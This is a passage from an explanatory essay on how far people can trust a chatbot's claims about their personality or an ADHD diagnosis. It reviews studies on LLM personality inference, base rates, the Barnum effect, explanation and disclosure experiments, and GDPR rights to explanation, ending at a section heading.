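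The estimates were reliable, with intraclass correlations across three runs of GPT-4o Mini ranging from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. But they correlated only weakly with how people had described themselves. The highest correlation was 0.25 for any trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for any single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy"). For extraversion, one model's estimates had a slightly negative correlation (−0.10).

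Agreement beyond what chance would produce was close to zero, even though in most settings the models came within one step of the right answer more than 70 percent of the time. The scale has so few steps that a guess near the middle is rarely far off. The models also rated people more favorably than the questionnaires did. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the questionnaires placed roughly 100 participants in the high range, and the models placed up to almost 300 more there.

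Asking the models to reason step by step didn't make the trait estimates more accurate. In a test with GPT-4o Mini, a 1,000-token excerpt worked much better than a 100-token one, but the full interview worked no better than the 1,000-token excerpt. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot will come to know Hannah simply by reading more of what she writes.

The questionnaire may be partly to blame. It has only two items per trait, and random error in either measurement lowers the correlation between them:

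observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.6 and the model 0.9, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of √0.54, or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.34. With these invented figures, the short questionnaire explains some of the gap but not most of it.

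### Personality from guided chats

Models do better when the conversation is designed to reveal personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation began with a question, such as whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long, exhausting day. A second model read all 20 of a person's transcripts and scored that person on the Big Five traits. The participants then completed a standard questionnaire with ten items per trait. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

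The researchers had hoped for 100 participants but had only 33, so the figures are rough. For a correlation of 0.40, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65, so the true value could be close to what Zhu and colleagues found or well above any correlation in this study. All the participants also had the conversations before they filled in the questionnaire. Someone who has just told a chatbot about forgetting an important errand may then rate herself as less organised, which would make the two methods agree more than they otherwise would.

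Matšenas and colleagues describe the scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism as statistically equivalent because they found no significant difference between the two methods' averages. A study of 33 people can easily miss a difference, as they concede for conscientiousness. Equal averages are also weak evidence that a method is accurate for individuals, since it could overrate half the participants, underrate the other half and still get the average right.

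Other studies also have conflicting results. *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text* had models score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched people's self-ratings as well as or better than established benchmarks, and the version published in 2026 encourages psychologists to use such models more widely. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes that the study didn't compare the models with friends or family, or test whether the results differ by age, gender or race. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores agreed better with self-reports the more researchers had adapted the model to the task, and that large unadapted models did worst. Hannah's chatbot is probably more like those unadapted models, since its makers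 designed it to answer questions, not to score personality.

A correlation of 0.4 is easier to judge as a rate of correct answers. Suppose a chatbot tells people only whether they are above or below the median on a trait, so that guessing would be right half the time. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of correct answers is:

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.4, the arcsine is about 0.41 radians. Dividing that by π gives 0.13, and adding 0.5 gives 0.63, so the chatbot would be right about 63 percent of the time. It would be right about 70 percent of the time at 0.58, the best result of Matšenas and colleagues, and about 58 percent at 0.25. A researcher could use a measure like this to compare large groups, but at 0.4 it would be wrong more than a third of the time when it told someone "you are an introvert." It would be wrong most often about people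 near the middle, where most people are.

"Right" here means only that the chatbot agrees with the questionnaire. Matšenas and colleagues call this kind of validation circular, because nobody can observe a person's true personality directly and the questionnaire is also a self-report. A chatbot that matched it perfectly would tell Hannah only what she would have said about herself.

### From an accurate test to a wrong diagnosis

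A diagnosis that applies to few people raises a further problem. Suppose 5 percent of a group have ADHD, and a chatbot says "ADHD" to 80 percent of those who have it (a sensitivity of 80 percent) and to 20 percent of those who don't (a specificity of 80 percent). These figures are illustrative and don't come from a test of any chatbot.

In a group of 1,000 people, 50 have ADHD, and the chatbot correctly identifies 40 of them. It also wrongly diagnoses 190 of the other 950, or 20 percent. Of the 230 people it says have ADHD, only 40, or about 17 percent, do. Someone who heard that the chatbot was "80 percent accurate" would probably expect a far higher figure. The false diagnoses outnumber the true ones because far more people in the group don't have ADHD than do.

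The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is 0.80/0.20 = 4, so the diagnosis multiplies the odds of having ADHD by four. The odds rise from 5:95 to 20:95, which is a probability of about 17 percent. The diagnosis is evidence of ADHD, since it more than triples the probability, but the probability is still low because it started at 5 percent.

Hannah's chance of having ADHD before the chatbot's diagnosis may not be 5 percent. If 30 percent of people with a year of trouble like hers have ADHD, then in a group of 1,000 such people, the same chatbot would diagnose 380 and be right about 240 of them, or 63 percent. So she needs to know how common ADHD is among people like her, which she can't learn from any study of the chatbot. She also needs to know how often the chatbot diagnoses ADHD in people who don't have it. The company could find that out by testing the chatbot on people whom psychiatrists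 have assessed, without having to understand the model's internals.

### Why it feels right

Hannah may reply that she doesn't need statistics, because she recognised herself the moment she read the answer. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, a classroom experiment that tested this feeling. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each a sketch supposedly based on their results. The students rated how well it described them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. They had all received the same sketch, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book. It contained sentences such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you."

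Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. The students were right to see themselves in the description, since most people do want others to like them, but they mistook a description that fits almost everyone for evidence that the test had revealed something about them. The likelihood ratio of such a sentence is close to 1. "You start more projects than you finish" may be similarly weak evidence of ADHD, because many people without ADHD would agree with it.

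Participants in the Tartu study by Matšenas and colleagues rated the accuracy of both their profiles, and both methods averaged about 4 out of 5 for every trait. The researchers take this as a sign that people accept assessment by conversation. But the two methods' scores for extraversion and agreeableness agreed only moderately, so some participants must have received clearly different scores for the same trait. If those participants found both scores accurate, their ratings can't be used to decide which score is better. Nobody in the study rated someone else's profile, so it is also unclear how much lower participants would have rated a wrong one.

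Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, came closer to Forer's design. They asked 238 people for their time and place of birth, gave them a short personality test, and had them invest $10,000 of virtual money over ten rounds of a game. The participants then read three predictions about their future investing. They were told that these came from astrology, personality psychology and an AI model, but the researchers had prepared them in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse. The three predictions each participant read had different introductions but were otherwise essentially the same.

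For the study's reference group, the estimated validity of a positive AI prediction was 5.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality psychology version scored about the same as the AI one. Since the content barely differed, the label "AI" apparently made the prediction more credible than the label "astrology" did.

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. With their rating of the personality prediction and other characteristics held constant, each additional point for astrology went with 0.31 more points for AI. People who scored higher on a separate questionnaire about belief in the paranormal also tended to rate the AI prediction higher. A more analytical style of thinking was not clearly linked to lower ratings for AI. Part of the link between the ratings may arise because some people give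 high marks to whatever a survey shows them. The researchers mention such biases in self-reports as a limitation.

Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity than positive ones, whatever the source. This puts the estimate for a negative AI prediction at 3.91, just below the neutral middle of the scale. So people mostly believed what the AI told them about themselves when it was flattering. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that includes this study, reports that participants also found positive predictions more personal, reliable and useful.

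Hannah may welcome a diagnosis of ADHD, even though it might look like a negative statement. If she wants it to be true, her feeling of recognition is even weaker evidence. Her reaction may still be useful if she reads the answer and thinks "that isn't me at all", because she may know something about herself that the chatbot doesn't.

### Checking a claim after hearing it

Once Hannah has read the diagnosis, her view of herself may no longer be independent of the chatbot. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that even an ordinary chat can shift how people describe themselves. In their study, 92 Americans rated themselves on 20 traits, from 0 to 100 percent, before and after talking to GPT-4o for about nine minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object,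 and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. GPT-4o also rated itself on the same traits 100 times, and the researchers averaged the results.

They added up the differences between each person's ratings and the chatbot's. Among those who had discussed personal topics, the total fell from 4.19 to 3.83, so the average gap per trait shrank from about 21 to 19 percentage points. The change after impersonal conversations was smaller and not statistically significant. People who had discussed personal topics also became slightly more similar to one another. Of the 46, 33 said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

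The shift was small, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it lasted beyond the session. They also don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that a pleasant chat may have put people in a better mood. If GPT-4o rated itself as cheerful and kind, a better mood would move people's ratings in the same direction, even if they hadn't taken anything from the chatbot's personality. The study also didn't test what happens when a chatbot tells people something about themselves, and the traits on the scale came up in only 13 of 1,919 turns of conversation.

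An explicit diagnosis could have a stronger effect than nine minutes of small talk, though this experiment can't show it. After reading that she has ADHD, Hannah might notice every lost key and forget the days when she worked for five hours without a break. She might also remember her schooldays differently. If she then takes an online ADHD questionnaire, her answers may partly repeat what the chatbot told her, and a high score would look like more independent confirmation than it is. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping" for a related process in which people change in response to how others classify them. If Hannah changed in this way, the chatbot's claim could become more accurate than it was when she first read it.

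Evidence from before the conversation avoids this problem. The chatbot can't have influenced Hannah's school reports from the age of 8 or the messages she sent to colleagues two years ago. Her mother's memories are also useful if Hannah asks what she was like at school before mentioning ADHD. If Hannah sees a psychiatrist, she can describe her difficulties before mentioning the chatbot's diagnosis.

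## What lay users gain from seeing the method

Hannah can look for her school reports herself, but only the company can tell her more about the chatbot. People often ask companies for "transparency", which can mean several things. The company could tell her that an AI wrote the answer, how such chatbots work in general, which of her messages led to the diagnosis, how often its diagnoses are wrong, or what it built the chatbot to achieve.

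We can judge a disclosure by what a lay user could do differently after seeing it. Someone who learns that an AI wrote an assessment can stop treating it as a doctor's opinion, and someone who learns that chatbots pick words partly at random can ask again and compare the answers. If Hannah sees the messages behind the diagnosis, she can spot one that was about her friend. An error rate would help her decide how much weight to give the diagnosis, and if she knew that the company wanted her to keep chatting, she could discount some of the chatbot's warmth. Experiments suggest that people sometimes use disclosures in these ways, but also that an explanation can make them more confident without improving their judgment.

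### Explanations that add no information

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, the person succeeded 60 percent of the time without giving a reason and 94 percent of the time after claiming to be in a rush. Saying "because I have to make copies" worked 93 percent of the time, even though it was true of everyone in the queue. With twenty pages, this empty reason made no difference, but claiming to be in a rush still helped.

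*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether something similar happens with software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and the third got "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but convey no information. Eiband and colleagues report that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. A study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate difference, so this doesn't show that the two work equally well. But Hannah should be wary if her chatbot writes "I said this because I analysed the patterns in your messages", since it could write that after any answer.

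Poor explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest and showed them an AI's predictions. Some participants also saw "bogus" explanations, plausible but unfaithful. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those shown bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those shown none. Perhaps the explanations gave people who already had an opinion something to disagree with. Hannah may have no opinion about what distinguishes ADHD from burnout, even though she has opinions about herself.

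In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording to express more or less certainty, to match the model's confidence as measured by its internal probabilities. People became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. So the wording of an explanation can help people judge an answer if it reflects how reliable the answer is.

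Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even though its answers were wrong. They suggest that sycophancy contributes to this, since people more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. If Hannah has suspected for years that she has ADHD, a long, detailed explanation of the diagnosis may convince her without giving her any new evidence.

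Even accurate explanations can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a thesis by Michael Chromik, concerns people who use a system's predictions without any training in machine learning. Chromik notes that critics accuse researchers of designing explanations for other experts instead. In 2021 he and colleagues showed non-technical users SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the features of the input. Forty people in supervised sessions and 107 online had to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of individual predictions. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it than they had before.

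In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people thought they understood everyday devices such as zips until they had to explain them. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Hannah can similarly test whether she understands why the chatbot diagnosed her by predicting what it would say about a colleague who misses deadlines but never loses track of time, then asking it. If her prediction is wrong, she understands less than she thought.

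### A mood meter that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) tested whether people would trust a system that had no information about them. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed, and a caption described it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random each time someone typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. Because short words like "the" and "of" didn't move it, the gauge seemed to respond only to meaningful ones.

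The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5, or "slightly accurate", on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate. Many tested it while they wrote. One participant typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm considered these words positive. Others made excuses for it, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the meter could detect how they really felt, beyond what the text expressed. One of them thought the writing alone deserved a nearly neutral reading, but connected the low reading to a difficult week.

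This was a small pilot study. Four of the participants came from the researchers' own connections, and the researchers changed the system after each of them. Nobody used a working meter for comparison. The drift would also have matched some people's writing by chance, which gave those people some reason to call the result accurate. People's tests of the meter are more instructive than their ratings. Typing "father" could hardly show that the meter wasn't measuring the text, because people took a rise as confirmation and explained away a fall. Typing the same sentence several times would have been a better test, since a meter that measured the text should have moved the same way each time. Hannah's repeated runs of her question follow the same logic.

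Springer and colleagues also describe KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its descriptions of them, but hesitated to even when they disagreed. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

### Showing people how the meter works

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) replaced the random meter with a working one. They took 6,249 short texts by 164 people who had also rated their moods, and picked the 600 words that best predicted the ratings. They gave each word a weight, and the meter combined the weights of the words someone typed. Its scores differed from people's own ratings by about 16 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

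In the main experiment, 41 people used this meter. Some saw only the gauge. The others also saw each listed word highlighted in a colour that showed whether the meter counted it as positive or negative. The highlighting disclosed nearly the whole method, which is possible only because the method is simple.

The highlighting helped people understand the meter. Some of those who saw only the gauge guessed that it measured their typing speed. Those who saw the highlighting noticed a real weakness in the meter, that it rated words one at a time and ignored their context. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter rated "thrilled" as very positive.

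People's ratings of the meter's accuracy depended on whether its reading matched their own view of their text. Those who saw the highlighting rated the meter as less accurate than those who didn't when the reading matched, and as more accurate when it didn't match. The experiment was small, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

The drop in confidence may have been reasonable, since people discovered that the meter could reach the right total while misreading individual words. The rise is more worrying, because seeing how the meter worked reassured people who thought it had misjudged their writing. Springer and Whittaker treat lower confidence partly as a design problem and suggest, for example, highlighting only words whose meaning is clear in any context. But a user deciding whether to believe a claim about herself might be better off seeing the mistakes.

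Hannah would learn much less about her diagnosis from a general description of how language models work, because the chatbot has no list of 600 words with fixed weights that she could inspect. But the description could still lead her to test how her stored notes and her wording affect the chatbot's answers.

### The messages behind an inference

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that inferred attributes from people's ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages it came from. Eighteen participants rated a set of inferences, about half of which the tool had picked because it scored them as especially sensitive. On average, participants rated their comfort with what they saw at 4.0 out of 5 and their interest at 4.33, and they averaged below 2 for feeling upset or afraid. One compared the experience to reading a journal.

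Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but not surprising, and 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. One participant read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected a system to reach it from her conversations.

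About 10 percent of the inferences made people uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, the tool had mistaken a single request for a lasting habit. Another 7 percent were accurate but still made people uncomfortable, and these often concerned emotional topics or details that could expose someone to discrimination. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences and restrict who could use the accurate ones. They were moderately comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with use by advertisers (2.58) or by outside tools that might act on participants' behalf (2.34).

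The links helped participants decide what to do about an inference, because they could see whether the tool had invented something or misread a message written for another purpose. One person had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting in business, and the tool had inferred an interest in acting. Similarly, if Hannah's chatbot inferred "takes ADHD medication" and linked to her question about her friend's prescription, she would probably recognise the mistake at once, even if she knew nothing about language models.

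The participants were regular ChatGPT users who knew more about AI than most people, and the researchers had designed their tool to keep these links. A commercial chatbot might not record which message an inference came from. A link shows only that a message was available when the tool made the inference. The tool might have reached the same conclusion without it, so running the tool again with the message removed would give stronger evidence about the cause.

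Showing people evidence can also convince them of more than it supports. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for about a month and then showed them what a model had concluded about their values, along with its evidence and reasoning. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model's predictions of their answers to a 57-item values questionnaire were only moderately accurate. It tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

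Participants objected when the model made too much of a passing remark or missed a cultural nuance. But a list of real quotations can support a wrong conclusion, because it leaves out everything the person never told the chatbot. Hannah wrote to hers mostly when work was late, so even an accurate selection from those conversations would contain little about projects she finished on time.

### Learning what a chatbot was trying to do

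Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, revealed a chatbot's goals to people who had been talking to it for weeks. The researchers built Day, which behaved like a friend, and 22 adults chatted with it over an average of 26 days. Before each conversation, one language model wrote a strategy for that person, and another followed it in the chat. The strategy was sometimes to go deeper into a topic and sometimes to keep changing topics. Participants knew Day was a chatbot but did not know about the strategies.

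In the closing interview, the researchers had participants review their conversations and read excerpts from other people's. They then showed each participant the psychological profile behind Day's replies, its advice on how to talk to that person, its memories of them and its goals for future conversations. One profile described someone with "deep-seated guilt", and a goal for that person was to explore its source.

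All 22 participants saw their earlier conversations differently after seeing the method. Half of them reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn something about them. One had believed that Day noticed their reluctance to go deeper, but that version of Day never went deeper with anyone. Hannah could make a similar discovery if she saw that the company had instructed her chatbot to name a likely condition whenever someone described a recurring problem. She would then know that its directness was not a sign of strong evidence.

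Participants disagreed about whether they wanted to know how the chatbot, Day, worked. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another remarked that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to vacuum. A third would rather not have known, because he expected to keep looking for hidden tactics. Sixteen participants still felt that Day had adapted to them in a meaningful way. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend letting users see a chatbot's strategy and memories when they want to, instead of showing everyone everything. However, the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether seeing how Day worked helped people judge its conclusions about them more accurately.

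### Disclosing the aim and disclosing the AI

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured how disclosures affect a chatbot's influence. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, chat with a bot that argued for it, and rate their support again. They randomly assigned people to three groups, all of which used the same bot. The first group saw no disclosure, and the second saw a prominent "AI generated" label. The third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

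Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points with the label and the instructions. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label alone larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Adding the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said afterwards that it had been an AI chatbot, and almost 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered one. European law now requires chatbots to give this kind of notice, but Hannah opened a chatbot app, so she would learn nothing new from a notice that an AI wrote her diagnosis. The notice would be more useful to someone who received an AI-written assessment on a clinic's letterhead. Even then,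 it might not make people more sceptical, since Lee and colleagues found that people gave a prediction about themselves more credit when it supposedly came from an AI than from astrology.

People who had seen the instructions were more aware that the bot was trying to persuade them. They also reported arguing against it more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most, and the order to hide the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself. The researchers chose policies on which a chatbot had been persuasive before. They also note that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices.

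The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate. The bot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. Someone who ignored a sound argument because the bot had an agenda was harder to persuade, but hadn't necessarily judged the argument better. Similarly, Hannah might dismiss a correct diagnosis if she learned that the company rewarded the chatbot for keeping her engaged.

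Disclosure may also change what people think of a chatbot without changing what they believe. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants learned halfway through a session that a chatbot had been secretly adapting to their physiological signals. They then rated the chatbot quite differently, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not change correspondingly. Because the disclosure always came at the halfway point, the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effect of time. Still, Hannah might lose trust in the company and continue to believe that she has ADHD.

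### Error rates people can use

An error rate bears more directly on whether Hannah has ADHD than any account of how the chatbot works. She could use it without understanding the model, as long as the company presented it well. In the earlier example, a chatbot that was "80 percent accurate" was right about only 40 of the 230 people it said had ADHD. The company could publish those two numbers.

In a 1995 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems of this kind, such as how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The students reasoned correctly about 16 percent of the time when the problems used percentages, and about 46 percent of the time when the same problems used counts of people. Counts make the calculation easier because they already reflect how common the condition is.

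An error rate would help Hannah only if it was measured on people like her. A chatbot might be accurate about people who come to a clinic after years of difficulty but often wrong about people who are merely behind at work. The rate would also have to apply to the current version of the model and to the way people really use it. If a company tests its chatbot on tidy case descriptions, the result may be a poor guide to the chatbot's accuracy over a year of conversations with memory turned on.

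There is no agreed test for a claim like "you are an old soul", so the company could report only how often its chatbot gives the same person the same answer.

### Methods that people can check themselves

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can understand instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she points out that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong. She also disputes that understandable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or the number of previous offences.

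Rudin's best-known example is a short set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. A defendant could apply the rules in a minute and notice if someone had entered the wrong number of offences. He could also see that they treat young men differently from young women, and object to that.

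The Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale, the most widely used screening questionnaire for ADHD in adults, can also be checked by hand. The short version has six questions, such as how often someone has trouble finishing the last details of a project. The answers range from "never" to "very often". The published scoring key gives a point for "sometimes" or more on the first three questions and for "often" or more on the other three. A total of four or more indicates that someone should have a fuller assessment.

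Suppose Hannah answers "sometimes" to the first three questions, "often" to the fourth, about putting off tasks that need a lot of thought, and "never" to the last two. She scores four points, and she can check this result in ways she can't check the chatbot's verdict. She can see that it depends on the fourth answer, because "sometimes" would have brought her down to three. The same answers always give the same score, a friend can add it up again, and psychologists have published comparisons of the questionnaire with clinical interviews.

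But she can't tell from the scoring key why these six questions and a threshold of four are the right ones. For that she has to rely on the researchers who tested the questionnaire. A published key also lets people choose the answers that produce the result they want, and the chatbot's diagnosis may already have influenced how she sees herself. None of the six questions is about sleep, although she has slept four hours a night since January. The questionnaire also only screens for ADHD and can't diagnose it.

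A chatbot could also ask Hannah about her sleep, and this flexibility is the best argument for using one. Rudin's case is also weaker for free text than for tables of meaningful items, since no short set of rules can interpret everything a person might write about their life. A chatbot could combine the two approaches. It could ask the six questions, show Hannah the key and add up her points, then separately discuss what else might explain the result. She could check the score herself and would know that the discussion rests on the chatbot's judgment.

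### When seeing is not enough

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the best-known case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people can see into a system without understanding it, and understand it without being able to change anything. Companies can bury important information in masses of documents. Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, though they may lack the time and training. It can also harm people by exposing private information, and descriptions of a constantly changing system soon go out of date. Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to examine the institutions and relationships around an algorithm as well as its code.

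Much of this applies to Hannah. She would probably learn less from 200 pages about the company's training data and reward signals than from one link to the March note. If she found an instruction she disliked, she couldn't make the company remove it. Participants in the chatbot studies wanted to act on what they saw. The users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed wanted to correct inferences and limit how those inferences were used, and 12 of the 22 people who talked to Day wanted to set rules for it, such as not digging too deep when they were tired.

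A common reply is that lay people rarely check complicated things themselves. Most people take a medicine without reading the trial data, relying instead on regulators, doctors, and rival researchers who have a reason to look for mistakes. Publishing a method can therefore protect Hannah even if she never reads it, because someone else might check it. Springer and colleagues propose that an independent regulator audit algorithms that make important decisions, much as officials check the scales in shops. A customer doesn't have to understand a scale if an inspector has tested it with known weights. An auditor could similarly test a chatbot that diagnoses ADHD on people whom psychiatrists have already assessed.

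Auditors could also check what a company discloses about its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that companies choose what to report and that these disclosures can mislead people, so they want them to be binding and open to audit.

Audits have limits too. A scale usually works the same way after the inspector leaves, but a company can change a chatbot's model or instructions the next day. An audit would show how often the chatbot is right about a group of people, not whether it was right about Hannah. The auditor would also need enough access and independence to give people good reason to trust the result. For a diagnosis, at least, Hannah can see a psychiatrist, who can assess her without knowing how the chatbot works.

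### Which disclosures would help Hannah

Suppose the company adds a "why this answer?" button to the chatbot. When Hannah presses it, she sees three notes from the chatbot's memory. Two are about missed deadlines, and the third reads "takes ADHD medication" and links to the message from March. She sees that the message was about her friend. She deletes the note and asks her question again in 20 new conversations, and the diagnosis appears in 7 of them instead of 16. The link helped her find the mistake, and the new runs suggest that the false note had made the diagnosis more likely.

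The button also shows that the chatbot was instructed to name a likely explanation instead of asking further questions. This instruction is not evidence for or against ADHD, but Hannah can now ask the chatbot to list other explanations and what would count against each. If it mentions lack of sleep, she has something useful to tell a doctor.

Below this, the company reports a test in which psychiatrists assessed people who had complained of trouble at work. Of every 100 people the chatbot said had ADHD, 35 did. If the test was sound and Hannah resembles these people, this number should affect her confidence more than anything else on the screen. A chance of about one in three might be a good reason to book an assessment, but not to tell her manager that she has ADHD. Her chance may be even lower, since the chatbot had a false note in its memory when it made the diagnosis.

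Of these disclosures, the error count would help her most with the diagnosis and the links with the false note. The note would still matter if she never asked about ADHD again, because the chatbot could use it when advising her on sleep, work or medication.

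## Legal rights to an explanation

The company in that example chose to add the button. If Hannah lives in the European Union and her chatbot has no such button, she can demand some of the same information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. How much she gets depends largely on whether anyone used the chatbot's statement to decide something about her.

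### Profiling and automated decisions

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A chatbot seems to be profiling when it infers ADHD from a year of messages about late work. But profiling alone doesn't clearly entitle anyone to an explanation.

Article 15 lets Hannah ask the company whether it holds personal data about her and get a copy. The copy should include conclusions the company generated itself, so she could find the note "takes ADHD medication" in it.

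Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. Companies must provide this information "at least" for the decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of an automatic refusal of online credit and online recruiting without human involvement.

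Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation.

Hannah's diagnosis affected her, but it is hard to call it a decision, because the chatbot only told her something and nobody refused her anything. That could change if someone else used the diagnosis. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. If an insurer bought a "probable ADHD" score and refused to cover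 Hannah mainly because of it, the score might count as a decision too.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading ruling on what a company must explain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

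The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation.

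CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information the agency had given her, yet the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year, so that CK could check the explanation.

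The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of how agencies usually calculate credit scores would not be enough.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. Lucie's bank, which showed her its whole network, would have failed this test. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and it must at least make clear which personal data the system used.

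The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. An invented example of such a counterfactual explanation is "if you had lived at your address for two more years, you would have passed". The Court left the judges in Vienna to decide whether one would be enough in her case.

The Court ruled that an agency that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the person's and decides what to disclose. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. CK may still never see the disputed information herself, even after the authority or court has reviewed it.

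### Could a company explain a language model's decision?

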